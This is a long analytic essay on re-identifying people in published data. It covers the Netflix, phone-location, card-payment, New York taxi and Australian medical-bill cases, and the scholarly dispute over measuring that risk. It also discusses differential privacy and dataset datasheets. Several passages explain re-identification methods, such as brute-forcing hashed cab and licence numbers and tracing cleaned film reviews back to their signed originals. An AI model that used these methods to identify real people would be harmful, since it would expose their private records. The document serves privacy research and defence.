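In 2009 Netflix announced a second contest and planned to include subscribers' ages, sexes and ZIP codes in the data. That December a group of subscribers sued over the ratings released for the first contest, under the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which restricts the disclosure of people's video rentals. One of them, a mother who sued anonymously, said that her film choices could reveal that she was a lesbian. The FTC also raised concerns. In March 2010 Netflix settled the lawsuit and cancelled the second contest, so no court decided whether the ratings had identified anyone.

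### Four places or four purchases

In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) examined fifteen months of location records for 1.5 million mobile-phone users. The data gave one location per hour, about as precise as the spacing of the phone company's antennas. Four combinations of place and time were enough to single out 95% of the users, even though many people commute at the same hours to the same districts.

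Making the data coarser reduced uniqueness surprisingly little. Uniqueness fell roughly in proportion to the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times as coarse would keep about four-fifths of its uniqueness (10^(−1/10) ≈ 0.79).

A second study, *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015), examined three months of credit-card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops. The data included the day of each payment but not the hour. The paper gives the example of an imaginary customer called Scott, who went to a bakery on 23 September and to a restaurant the next day. If only one person in the data visited both places on those days, anyone who knows about the two visits can find Scott's record and see the rest of his purchases.

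Four randomly chosen shop visits were enough to single out 90% of customers. Knowing the approximate price of each purchase raised the risk by 22% on average. Women were slightly easier to single out than men (93% against 89%), and people with high incomes were easier than people with low ones (93% against 88%), apparently because these groups divided their time among shops differently. The average rate for a whole dataset can therefore understate the risk to some groups.

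De Montjoye and colleagues also made the data much coarser. They replaced each shop with an area containing 350 shops, each day with a 15-day period and each price with a broad range. Four purchases then singled out fewer than 15% of customers, but ten singled out more than 80%, and a colleague who often has lunch with the target could easily know that many.

### The objection to the card study

Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, argue that these figures are probably too high. The 1.1 million customers were only part of their country's population, so a customer who was unique among them might not be unique in the country. An attacker would also have to connect a unique record to a name.

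The first point could make a large difference. Suppose the average customer has a 90% chance of having no match among 1.1 million people. If everyone's purchases were equally distinctive, the chance of having no match in a country of 11 million would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Uniqueness in such a country could therefore be far below 90%. It would probably still be well above 35%, because people's habits differ, and those with very unusual habits remain unique however large the population is.

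The objection does not apply if the attacker already knows that the target is in the data. A colleague who has seen Scott's bank card may know this, and then only the other people in the data can be confused with him. Evidence from larger populations also suggests that being one of many people is not enough to prevent identification. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, a later study, estimated the risk at 22% or more and compared this with the 5% limit that a United Nations data centre treats as acceptable.

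Two known journeys may be enough to put a name to a travel record. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how two researchers looked for themselves in published data from Myki, the public-transport card of the Australian state of Victoria. The exact start time of one researcher's morning journey matched 48 cards, and adding an evening journey left only one. The other researcher's first journey matched 59 cards, and a second again left only one. Each card first appeared in the data when its owner had bought or activated it, which confirmed the match. The researchers knew their travel times to the second from their online accounts. A fellow passenger would know the times less precisely and would probably need more journeys.

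Sánchez and colleagues also criticized how the card study made its data coarser. It had used fixed ranges for each column separately, and a fixed range may contain only one person. They preferred k-anonymity, which forms groups from the actual records. Because the card data was not public, they tested this on an artificial version of the records of nearly 4 million hospital patients in California. An attacker who knew everything except the medical details could single out 75% of the patients in the untreated data. After Sánchez and colleagues put similar patients into groups of at least two, the attacker could single out none with certainty, and the data lost less detail than under the safest of the fixed ranges.

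De Montjoye and Pentland replied in *Response to Comment on "Unique in the shopping mall"* (2016) that the artificial patients bore "no resemblance to modern high-dimensional data sets". This seems right for card payments. The patient table had a limited set of columns, whereas a payment history has, in effect, one for every shop on every day. The comment's objection still holds against treating 90% as the probability that a stranger could name a customer. The study measured the share of customers an attacker could single out, given four correct facts about each.

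### New York's taxi licences

In all these cases, the codes themselves did not reveal identities, so attackers relied on the behaviour recorded beside them. In the New York taxi trip records that became public in 2014, even the codes failed to conceal the numbers they replaced. The city's taxi regulator had replaced each cab number and driver's licence number with a *hash*, the output of a function that turns any text into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same input always produces the same string, and a good hash function cannot practically be run backwards.

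But an attacker can recover the original values without running the hash function backwards if there are few possible inputs. Many New York cab numbers consist of a digit, a letter and two more digits, as in 7B42, which allows 10 × 26 × 10 × 10 = 26,000 combinations. A computer can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and list each result next to its original number. The attacker then looks up each hash from the taxi data in the list to find the cab number. Six-digit driver's licence numbers allow a million combinations, which take little longer to hash. The attacker has to know which hash function the publisher used, but only a few are common, and the length of the output narrows the choice.

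This exposed the drivers and some passengers. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* mentions that press photographs of celebrities often show the number of the cab they are getting into. Anyone with such a photograph and a rough idea of the time could find the trip in the data and see where it ended.

Longer codes can fail in a similar way. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back at their Netflix work, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) point out that companies often trade personal data under supposedly anonymous codes that are really hashed phone numbers or e-mail addresses. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, few enough for a fast computer to try them all. Nobody can try every possible e-mail address, but a company can hash the addresses it already has and look for matches. The 14-character worker codes from Mechanical Turk have the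 same weakness when hashed. There are too many possible codes to try, but anyone who has hired workers on the site has a list of real ones to test.

The taxi regulator could have prevented the reversal by assigning each cab and driver a random code, or by combining each number with a long secret key before hashing it. But neither step would have hidden the trips. All of one driver's journeys would still carry the same code, and the place where the driver's shifts usually begin and end may be close to home. A photograph of a celebrity getting into a cab would still show a street corner, and perhaps the time. If only one trip in the data began there at that minute, an attacker could identify it without the cab number.

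## The dispute over whether re-identification risk can be measured, 2009 to 2025

By 2009 researchers and reporters had identified Governor Weld's hospital record, one AOL user's searches and, very probably, two Netflix subscribers' ratings. These four people were among more than 1.2 million in the three datasets. Some scholars concluded that nobody can safely publish detailed records about people. Others concluded that the three publishers had prepared their data badly, and that attackers rarely identify anyone in data that experts have properly de-identified.

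### Useful or anonymous

In 2010 the law professor Paul Ohm took the first view in *Broken Promises of Privacy*. Privacy laws in the US and Europe exempted anonymised data, and Ohm thought the exemption rested on a mistake. "Data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both," he wrote. His main reason was that a publisher cannot predict what outside information an attacker will have. He also argued that each successful match adds to that information, making the next one easier.

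Ohm cited an experiment by the computer scientists Justin Brickell and Vitaly Shmatikov as evidence of the trade-off. They applied k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness to a dataset and compared each resulting version with one that kept only the sensitive column. k-anonymity preserved much of the data's value to a researcher but hardly hindered an attacker, while the stricter methods hindered the attacker but destroyed most of the value.

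Yakowitz (2011), in *Tragedy of the Data Commons*, objects that this result follows from the experiment's definition of a privacy breach. Brickell and Shmatikov counted a breach whenever the frequency of a sensitive value in a subgroup differed from its frequency in the whole dataset. Under that definition, a higher cancer rate in one district counts as lost privacy, although it is what an epidemiologist hopes to find. Yakowitz also gives a counterexample to Ohm's slogan. A table with only sex and drug purchases can show whether women buy certain drugs as often as their diagnoses would suggest, and it need not identify anyone. This works for a narrow table that answers one question, but creators of machine-learning datasets usually want a rich collection that others can use in ways nobody has thought of yet.

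Yakowitz, then at Brooklyn Law School, feared that people would withdraw their records from research to avoid a remote danger. She knew of no case in which anyone had re-identified a person in order to exploit or humiliate them. In the only case she found that was not a demonstration, journalists had linked court filings to a file of disciplinary actions against unnamed doctors. Criminals had easier ways to get personal data, such as the break-in that exposed eight million prescription records in Virginia. Ohm answers that re-identification can happen in secret, since a marketing firm that matched a dataset to its own customers would have no reason to disclose it. The lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is low. It still has some value, because other secret abuses of data have come to light.

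### Fourteen attacks

Khaled El Emam, a health-data researcher in Ottawa, tried to count re-identification attacks instead of relying on anecdotes. In *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011), he, Jonker and colleagues screened about 1,500 articles for attacks in which somebody had actually identified people, excluding studies that only estimated the risk. They found fourteen attacks, six of them on health data. On average, the attackers had identified 26% of the records, or 34% in health data. These averages are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 5% to 48% overall and 0% to 74% for health data.

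Some of the individual results suggest that an average may not mean much anyway:

| Data | People identified |
|---|---|
| Massachusetts insurance records | 1 of 135,000 |
| AOL searches | 1 of 657,000 |
| Netflix ratings | 2 of 50 |
| Illinois cancer registry | 18 of 20 |
| US patient records treated to the federal health privacy standard | 2 of 15,000 |

Sweeney looked for only one of the 135,000 people, and found him. For Netflix, the second number is roughly how many people the researchers looked for, whereas for AOL it is everyone in the data. A low rate can therefore mean that the people in the data were hard to identify or that the attacker stopped after one success.

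El Emam and colleagues put more weight on how the publishers had prepared the data. Only two of the fourteen attacks were on data treated to a recognised standard. One compared British census records with a household survey and produced few confirmed matches. The other was a test that the US health department commissioned. Yakowitz reports that a team of statisticians compared 15,000 treated patient records with a commercial database, searched other sources by hand and correctly identified two people, or 0.013%.

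This is the best evidence that careful treatment works, but it is one test of one kind of attacker, a stranger with purchased data. Nobody tested what the patients' colleagues could have done. El Emam and colleagues called the evidence insufficient to judge de-identification. They noted that researchers may not publish failed attacks and that criminals would not publish successful ones. In a *Correction* (2015), El Emam, Jonker and colleagues disclosed that El Emam had founded a company, Privacy Analytics, a fact omitted from the original statement of interests. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a much later paper, still relies on the same six health attacks and 0.013% figure.

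The Illinois result comes from a court case in which a newspaper sought the ZIP code, diagnosis date and cancer type of patients in the state's registry, to see whether cases clustered in certain places. Sweeney testified for the state that she had identified most of the patients with one rare cancer using about $2,000 worth of public and semi-public data, and that anyone who could use a spreadsheet could do the same. In 2006 the Illinois Supreme Court disagreed, attributing her success to her expertise. Yakowitz adds that Sweeney had worked out the likely names from the purchased data alone and used the registry only to check them. But such a check can turn a guess about someone's cancer into near certainty.

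Ohm had already answered the charge that he relied on badly prepared data. He wrote that AOL and Netflix employed experts, so less skilled publishers probably do worse, and that better methods cannot protect files people have already copied. Yakowitz conceded part of this, citing an audit of school results from several American states in which every state had made mistakes in its anonymisation.

### One record, three probabilities

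El Emam and others measure re-identification risk as a probability that depends on what the attacker knows and wants. Suppose a university publishes records on a random 1% of a region's million residents. One of the 10,000 records describes a divorced teacher born in 1975. No other record in the sample matches this description, but 39 other people in the region do.

A colleague who knows that the teacher took part has only one record to choose from, so the probability of a correct match is 1. In general, this probability is 1/f, where f is the number of matching records in the sample.

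If 40 people in the population match a record and nothing else distinguishes them, a stranger who does not know who took part has a 1/40 chance, or 2.5%, of guessing the right person. In general, the chance is 1/F, where F is the number of people in the population who match the record.

A marketing company might want to name as many of the 10,000 people as possible and not care which ones. It would look at the average of 1/F over all n records:

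(1/n) × Σ 1/F

Suppose a company tries to match 10,000 records to named people. If 9,000 of the records each fit 40 people and the other 1,000 each fit only one, the company can expect 225 + 1,000 = 1,225 correct matches, or about 12%. That figure is an average, and the company could still name 1,000 people with certainty. Specialists distinguish three types of attacker, which they call the prosecutor, the journalist and the marketer.

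Jiang, Mosquera and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing*, also calculate the probability that an attacker will find a randomly chosen resident's record. If every record is unique in the sample, the probability here is 10,000 in a million, or 1%. It is low because 99% of residents are not in the data, but their absence does not protect the people who are.

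Jiang and colleagues report that data custodians commonly accept a re-identification probability of up to 0.09, a limit that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada also use. This corresponds to groups of about eleven people. The teacher's record is well below the limit if the attacker is the stranger but far above it if the attacker is the colleague, so a claim that the risk is below 9% means little unless it specifies the attacker.

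### The Heritage Health Prize

The dispute intensified in 2014, when Ontario's privacy commissioner, Ann Cavoukian, and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, published a defence of de-identification. ITIF's *Setting the Record Straight* (2014) summarises their position that strong de-identification lets people analyse data without threatening privacy, and that commentators had misread the research on re-identification attacks.

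Within a month, Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied in *No silver bullet* that there was no evidence that de-identification works in theory or in practice. Narayanan had carried out the Netflix attack with Shmatikov. Cavoukian and Castro had described that attack as identifying two of 480,189 subscribers, or 0.0004%, although Narayanan and Shmatikov had looked for only a few dozen people. Narayanan and Felten compared this reasoning to watching a video of someone defeating a car's security system and concluding that only one car in a million was at risk.

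They also called the calculation of re-identification probabilities "a fundamentally meaningless exercise". Their main example was the Heritage Health Prize, a $3 million contest to predict patients' future health from insurance claims. El Emam's team had prepared the data, which covered 113,000 patients. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* reports that a simulated attack correctly re-identified 0.84% of them, or about 950. It also gives a more cautious figure of about 5.8%. This assumes that an attacker would be certain to identify the roughly 0.8% of patients whose re-identification probability was above the team's limit of 5%, and would have a 5% chance with everyone else (0.8% + 99.2% × 5%).

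The organisers had asked Narayanan to attack the same data. El Emam's team had assumed that an attacker would not know the order of events, such as whether a patient's heart attack came before a broken arm. Narayanan assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit, though not the month or day. This raised the estimated share of patients who could be re-identified to as much as 12.5%, or about 14,000 patients.

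A fifteenfold difference from such a modest change is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but each figure still describes the risk from a particular attacker. A neighbour, for example, would often know the year of a heart attack. Narayanan also accepted that no large public database of medical histories seemed to exist for an attacker to match against, and that El Emam's team had done the job as well as anyone could. The 12.5% is therefore the share of patients exposed to someone who already knows when they saw a doctor, not a prediction of how many a stranger would identify.

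El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, responded that nobody had claimed de-identification was a silver bullet. ITIF's *Meet the New "De-Identification Deniers"* (2014) compared the critics to Lord Kelvin, who had declared flying machines impossible. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Barth-Jones thought the argument depended on the meaning of "work". De-identification doesn't work if it has to guarantee privacy, but people accept seatbelts and door locks because they greatly reduce a risk.

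The comparison is weaker for published data, which nobody can withdraw. Narayanan, Huey and Felten argue in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (2015) that such data also becomes more vulnerable to re-identification over time.

### Who is unique in the population

Publishers sometimes release only a sample of their data so that an attacker cannot be sure of a match. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, imagine an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one record with John Doe's birth date, sex, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out.

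To test this defence, Rocher and colleagues estimated how likely such a match is to be right. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen person has a certain combination of values, and n the size of the population. The probability that nobody else shares the combination is

ξ = (1 − p)^(n−1)

A match can be right even if someone does share it, because an attacker who has to choose between two people will pick the right one half the time. Allowing for this, the probability of a correct match is

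κ = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (n·p)

For Governor Weld, ξ is 58% and κ is 77%. Adding his number of children, five, would have raised κ to 99.8%. Like Barth-Jones's 62%, the 77% is probably too low, because the calculation leaves out the voter list.

Estimating p is the difficult part, since a rare combination may appear in a sample once or not at all. Rocher and colleagues estimated how common each value was in its own column, measured how strongly each pair of columns was related, and combined the results with a Gaussian copula, a standard method for building a joint distribution from such estimates. Fifteen columns require only 105 pairwise relationships. They tested the method on 210 populations from census and survey data for which they knew the true answers. From 1% samples, they misjudged the share of unique people by about four percentage points on average. When the model gave a record more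 than a 95% chance of being unique, it was wrong about one time in fifteen.

Their best-known result is that fifteen demographic facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The insurer's defence is therefore weak when a record contains many facts. But Barth-Jones (2015) had already complained that researchers confuse being unique in a sample, unique in a population and identifiable by name. The 99.98% figure measures only uniqueness in a population. To identify someone from such a record, an attacker would need the same fifteen facts about a named person, with few errors. Yakowitz had argued that errors in both datasets usually prevent such matching. An employer or a data broker might still hold enough accurate facts about many people.

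Jiang and colleagues, who include El Emam, criticise uniqueness for the opposite reason, that it can make data look too safe. If everyone in a population has exactly one double, nobody is unique, yet an attacker's guess is right half the time. They recommend estimating the average of 1/F instead. They too use copulas, averaging the results of two models, and their median error stayed below 0.05. By 2022, then, researchers with opposite views on releasing data were using closely related models, Rocher and colleagues to argue against releasing such data and Jiang and colleagues to prepare an Ontario COVID-19 survey for release.

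The formula for κ also shows what happens as a population grows. Suppose one person in a million has a certain combination:

| Population | Probability that a match is correct |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 10% |

The average for a whole dataset falls more slowly, because some people have combinations far rarer than one in a million. In 2025 Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye published a scaling law for how identification success changes as the population grows. Such a law is useful because researchers usually test attacks on small groups. The Yelp experiment, for example, might have succeeded much less often with millions of candidate accounts.

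### The medical bills of 2.9 million Australians

In August 2016 Australia's health department published thirty years of medical and prescription bills for a 10% sample of the population, about 2.9 million people. The department had encrypted the codes for patients and doctors, removed some rare events and shifted every date by up to two weeks. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) describe how they worked out how the doctors' codes were encrypted, after which the department withdrew the file. They then showed that they could identify patients without decrypting any codes.

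Vanessa Teague first looked for herself in the data, which included 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Of these, 59 had given birth in the same years as two of her children were born, and 23 of the 59 lived in her home state. None matched the children's exact birthdays, even allowing for the shifted dates, so she was apparently not in the sample. If she had been, a few ordinary biographical facts would have been enough to single her out.

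The team then searched for public figures, using births, operations and sports injuries reported in the news and on Wikipedia. Seven of the 43 searches matched a single record, and the team thought three or four of these matches were right. That estimate is plausible because a 10% sample should contain about four of any 43 people.

The researchers checked the matches against a separate government table that counted each type of treatment by month, state and age group for the whole population. One politician's tuberculosis test seemed to match a record, but the table showed four such tests in that state, period and age group, and the match turned out to be false. The table could also confirm matches. It listed 91,522 treatments that were the only one of their type in their month, state and age group, with none in the month before or after, and 4,919 of these had a matching record in the sample.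 Anyone who knew those patients could have been certain of finding them. Publishing statistics about a whole population therefore reduces the protection that sampling provides.

Blurring the dates further would have reduced the risk only gradually. With the two-week shift, more than 55,000 mothers had a unique combination of their own birth year and their children's birthdays. A shift of up to four weeks would have left 30,000 unique, and a shift of up to 90 days would still have left more than 9,000 while spoiling much research on pregnancy.

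Companies could have identified people on a larger scale. Of the 2.1 million patients with bills in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique yearly total of government payments. A private health insurer that knew a customer's totals could have found the matching record and read decades of medical history. The insurer would see only some of the bills, but it could compare several years. No public search could reveal this risk, because the data needed for the match is in the insurer's own files.

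Yakowitz had proposed that publishers remove direct identifiers, then either keep groups of at least five or make sure outsiders cannot know who is in the sample. The Australian file was a random sample, so it seems to have met the second condition. Culnane and colleagues found that sampling greatly helped the 90% of people left out but did little for the rest.

*Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* reports that Australia's privacy regulator nevertheless found that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable" under the law. The government also tried and failed to make it a crime to re-identify people in data it had published. Culnane and colleagues objected that such a law would discourage researchers from reporting faults but would not stop an insurer from matching records in private. Yakowitz supported criminal penalties, but only for someone who revealed a person's identity together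 with a non-public fact, so that researchers could keep testing data.

### Differential privacy

Narayanan and Felten made one exception to their attack on risk estimates. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced in 2006, gives a guarantee that does not depend on what the attacker knows. The publisher adds random noise to a result so that it would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

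Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, then e^ε is about 1.105, so including a person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

Ohm describes an attacker who knows that the target was the only man to visit a clinic on Thursday afternoon. If the clinic discloses how many of that afternoon's male patients have depression, the exact count, 0 or 1, reveals whether he has it. A differentially private system could add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, here 10, so the answer would typically be off by about 10 and might be −7 or 12. An attacker who had thought depression 50% likely could then raise that estimate to at most 52.5%, even knowing everything about every other patient. The same noise would barely affect a count of 5,000.

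Differential privacy covers only what a person's own data reveals, as does the EDPB's comparison of releases with and without that person's records. In an example of Dwork's that Ohm repeats, an attacker knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Publishing that average would reveal her height to the attacker, but the average would be almost the same if nobody had measured her.

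The method suits statistics because each person contributes only a little to the result. It can also suit trained models, because a developer can limit how much any one person's data changes the model during training and add noise to each change.

Records published word for word cannot satisfy differential privacy. The review from Port Ellery appears in the release with probability 1 if it is in the data, and with probability practically 0 if its author never wrote it. The inequality would then require 1 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is false for every ε. The publisher would have to replace the original text with something that would be nearly as likely to appear without her review in the data, such as statistics or artificial reviews.

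Differential privacy has drawbacks even where it is suitable. Ohm points out that noise in census figures could lead a city to run a bus line for elderly residents in the wrong place. Privacy losses also accumulate, so ten answers with ε = 0.1 each can add up to ε = 1. At ε = 10 the factor e^ε is about 22,000, which guarantees almost no protection, so "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. The protection also depends on whether the guarantee covers just one record or everything a person contributed, since protecting each review separately may not protect someone who wrote fifty.

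### Where the two camps part

The two camps' practical advice overlaps considerably. Neither thinks removing names is enough. El Emam and colleagues recommended adding contracts that forbid re-identification, and Narayanan and Felten also list legal agreements among a data publisher's options. Narayanan and Felten quote Cavoukian and Castro as accepting that data with many facts about each person may have to be shared only with researchers under tight legal restrictions.

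Yakowitz disagrees with Narayanan and Felten about which attackers a publisher must plan for. She would protect people against anyone using public records and rely on criminal law to deal with prying colleagues. Otherwise, she argues, the most talkative people in a dataset would determine whether anyone could publish it. Narayanan and Felten include spouses, rivals and data brokers. For the divorced teacher, this choice alone changes the probability of re-identification from 2.5% to 100%.

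They also disagree about the burden of proof. Yakowitz would assume that re-identification does not happen until there is evidence that it does, while Narayanan and Felten want evidence that a method will withstand any attack. Their standards of success differ too. El Emam (2015) calls data de-identified when the probability of assigning the right identity to a record is very small, which some tables can achieve, whereas no useful dataset can achieve Ohm's perfect anonymity.

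More data would not settle these questions, because they are partly about how much risk to impose on people who may never have agreed to it. The answers also depend heavily on the kind of release. El Emam's approach is persuasive for a table with a few coarse columns that goes to vetted researchers under contract. A public collection of reviews, transcripts or activity logs contains many facts about each person, and anyone can read them. Even Cavoukian and Castro did not claim that de-identification alone would be enough for that kind of release.

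## What dataset documentation asks and what creators answer, 2018 to 2026

People who publish machine-learning datasets are more likely to answer a question about re-identification on a form than to calculate its probability. One widely adopted form, the datasheet, began in a March 2018 draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018). They pointed out that even a cheap resistor comes with a datasheet listing its operating conditions and test results, whereas many datasets had little or no documentation, and proposed that dataset creators write datasheets too.

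The first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* included a question about whether the data contained information that "might be considered sensitive or confidential", with personally identifying information as an example. The final version, from 2021, added a separate question on identifying individuals: "Is it possible to identify individuals ..." "Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, as opposed to companies. Creators who answer yes have to describe how.

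The phrase "in combination with other data" covers auxiliary data, such as the hospital's staff page in the Port Ellery example. The word "possible" sets a very low threshold, because the question leaves out how likely identification is, who might attempt it and when. Creators who took the question literally would have to answer yes for almost any collection of text that people wrote.

Gebru and colleagues tested their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, then reworded them to discourage yes/no answers. They wanted the answers to help creators reflect on their data and users decide whether to use it, and a bare yes or no does little for either. The rewording only half succeeded for the question about identification, because creators who answer no still don't have to explain. Yet a no needs more explanation than a yes, because one example is enough to justify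 a yes, whereas a no depends on what the creators looked for, which outside sources they considered and whether anyone tried to find a person.

### The neighbouring questions

Other questions cover the content of the data. One is about confidential material, such as private messages or what a patient tells a doctor. Another is about sensitive data, and its many examples include religion, political opinions, sexual orientation, health, finances, location and criminal history. The answer to that question would be yes for the Port Ellery review, since its writer mentions coeliac disease and the town where she works.

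Some questions about collection cover whether the creators got the data from the people themselves or from somewhere else, whether they notified those people, and whether the people consented. Creators should also provide the exact wording of any notice or consent form, explain how someone can withdraw consent, and describe any analysis they made of the dataset's effects on the people in it.

Two questions elsewhere on the form also matter for identification, although they are not about privacy. The first is whether the dataset makes relationships between its records explicit, for example through a reviewer code. The second is whether the creators kept the raw data, with a request for a link to it. If the creators removed names from the published version, that link may still lead to the names.

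Creators can skip the identification question if their dataset does not relate to people. Gebru and colleagues recommend interpreting "relate to people" broadly, to include any text written by people. Microsoft's datasheet template has a separate question about whether the dataset relates to people. A creator who thinks of restaurant reviews as data about restaurants could answer no and never reach the questions about people.

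The form also follows the dataset's own timetable. Creators should read most of the questions before they collect anything, answer them after collection, and update the datasheet when they update the data. Reading the questions early helps because a team that sees the identification question in time can decide not to collect birth dates. But the risk of identification can grow while the dataset stays the same, and nothing in this timetable would prompt the creators to reconsider their answer.

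### Replacing legal questions with factual ones

The 2018 draft ended with a section on legal and ethical considerations, which included a direct question about whether the dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Gebru and colleagues later broke up the section because product teams were more likely to answer such questions when they appeared beside the relevant stage of the work. Following feedback from a team of lawyers, the researchers also removed the questions about compliance and added factual ones, so that creators would not have to make legal judgements.

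The draft's sample datasheets, for two well-known datasets of faces and film reviews, show why this was sensible. According to these datasheets, neither the faces nor the raw film reviews complied with the GDPR. Both conclusions may be right, but the reasons given do not establish them. The reason given for the faces was that nobody had asked the subjects for consent, but consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. The reason given for the raw reviews was that they contained personally identifying information, but the regulation sets conditions for using such information and does not forbid it.

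A factual answer such as "we did not notify anyone" is easier to get right, and a lawyer in any country can apply the local law to it. Companies may also be more willing to give one. The draft had warned that extra detail in a datasheet could expose an organisation to legal or public-relations risks, and few organisations would want to state publicly that they were breaking the law.

The two versions differ in several ways that affect privacy:

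| Subject | Draft of 2018 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | An example within the question on sensitive or confidential data | A separate question, including combination with other data |
| GDPR | Asks whether the dataset complies | Asks for facts that bear on compliance |
| Harm to people | Asks whether the data could expose them to harm or legal action | Asks about risks from future uses, and whether anyone analysed the impact on them |
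| Privacy guarantees | Asks what guarantees people received and how the creators ensure them | No separate question |
| Time limits | No question | Asks whether people were told that their data would later be deleted |

The question about guarantees was useful. If a research team told participants that nobody would recognise them, readers of the datasheet should know, because the published data has to meet that standard. The final form recovers some of this information by requesting the wording of notices and consent forms.

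### A dataset of named faces

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts released Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007 to test whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. The dataset contains 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people from online news articles. Each picture is labeled with the person's name, taken from the news caption.

The draft asked whether a dataset contained sensitive or confidential information, and gave personally identifying information as its example. Gebru and colleagues answered that their dataset contained no confidential information, since all of it came from news stories. Their next answer, however, describes the dataset as consisting only of "faces and associated names". Because the question combined several ideas, they could answer one and pass over the rest. The final version's separate question would have prevented this, and the answer to it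 would have had to be yes.

They also judged that there was "minimal risk for harm" because the data was already public. Each photograph was already public on its own page, but the dataset puts thousands of faces and names into one file, in a standard size and ready for software to compare. The file can serve as auxiliary data for identifying the same people in other pictures, including unlabelled ones.

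Some of the photographs show other people. The datasheet tells users to ignore these faces as "background", which makes sense when training software to compare the named faces. But the people in the background are as visible as the two diners in the Port Ellery photo, and the answers about privacy cover only people who appeared in the news. The final version of the paper omits this datasheet and keeps only the one for film reviews.

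### Testing the film-review datasheet

The film reviews are a better test of a privacy statement's value, because the dataset's creators did remove names. Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University first released the dataset in 2002. They had collected the reviews from a newsgroup (an early kind of public discussion forum) archived on the film site IMDb.

In the final version, Gebru and colleagues answer the identification question separately for the raw and cleaned data. The raw data still has the name and e-mail address that each author posted under, while automatic processing removed both from the cleaned data. They add that the names and addresses are "already public on the internet newsgroup archive". This answer covers direct identification but doesn't address whether combining a cleaned review with other data could reveal who wrote it, which the question also asks.

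In the blog post *Thumbs Up?* (2023), a programmer at skeptric in effect shows how to trace cleaned reviews back to the reviewers' names. The post repeats Pang and Lee's original experiment, in which software sorted reviews into favourable and unfavourable. The version of the cleaned data used there has 1,386 reviews, each in its own file, and every file name ends in a number. A companion download from the same Cornell website holds nearly 28,000 of the original web pages, numbered in the same way. The programmer wrote a short function that takes the number of a cleaned review and opens the original page, which has the reviewer's name at the top. The programmer wanted to see why a simple list of words had misclassified certain reviews, and revealed the names only as a by-product.

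The datasheet includes one cleaned review as a sample, along with its file name, which contains the number that should lead to the signed original.

Pang and Lee could have prevented this method by renumbering the files or keeping the original pages private. Anyone could still have copied a distinctive sentence from a review and searched for it, though this would have been slower. The archive on IMDb no longer exists, but skeptric notes that two other archives still hold the newsgroup. There are also few possible authors, since the 2,053 reviews from which Pang and Lee drew their final selection were written by only 144 people. By comparison, the software that matched Yelp reviews by their letter pairs had to choose among nearly 2,000 contributors. A typical review in Pang and Lee's cleaned data is about 700 words long.

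The answer for the cleaned version should therefore also have been yes. Gebru and colleagues may well be right that the risk of harm to the reviewers is minimal. The reviewers signed their work, at least some of them added copyright notices, and they may have been glad for readers to know who wrote it. Gebru and colleagues give two other reasons, that the reviews were already public and that the cleaned version has no names or e-mail addresses. But the first reason undermines the second, because a reader can use the signed public copies to put the names back.

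The final datasheet corrected some of the draft's answers but not this one. In the draft, one answer said that names had been removed from the cleaned version, and another said that "most names" had been. The final version dropped the second answer along with the question about privacy guarantees, so readers no longer learn that some names may remain. On confidential data, the draft said that the names were already public. In the final version, Gebru and colleagues answered instead that they did not know, which was more accurate because they had not created the dataset and relied on its documentation.

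Changing the format of the text offers some protection, but perhaps less than it seems to. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, a later and larger collection with 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, comes both as raw text and as a "bag of words", which records how often each word occurs in a review but not the order of the words. Nobody can search the web for a sentence from a bag of words. However, someone with copies of the public reviews could compute the same counts for each one and look for a match, since two long reviews are very unlikely to have identical counts. The conversion also makes the data useless for tasks that depend on word order.

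### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Versions of the datasheet spread quickly. Product teams at Microsoft, Google and IBM tried it, and Google researchers published a shorter "data card" with Open Images, a large image collection. Many creators now see these questions on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets and models. Each dataset there can have a documentation page called a *dataset card*, and the site suggests a template for it.

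Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all the dataset cards on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of 24,065 datasets, 14,011 had a card, but 6,578 of those cards were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had any text on their cards. The other 16,632 therefore had no privacy statement on the site.

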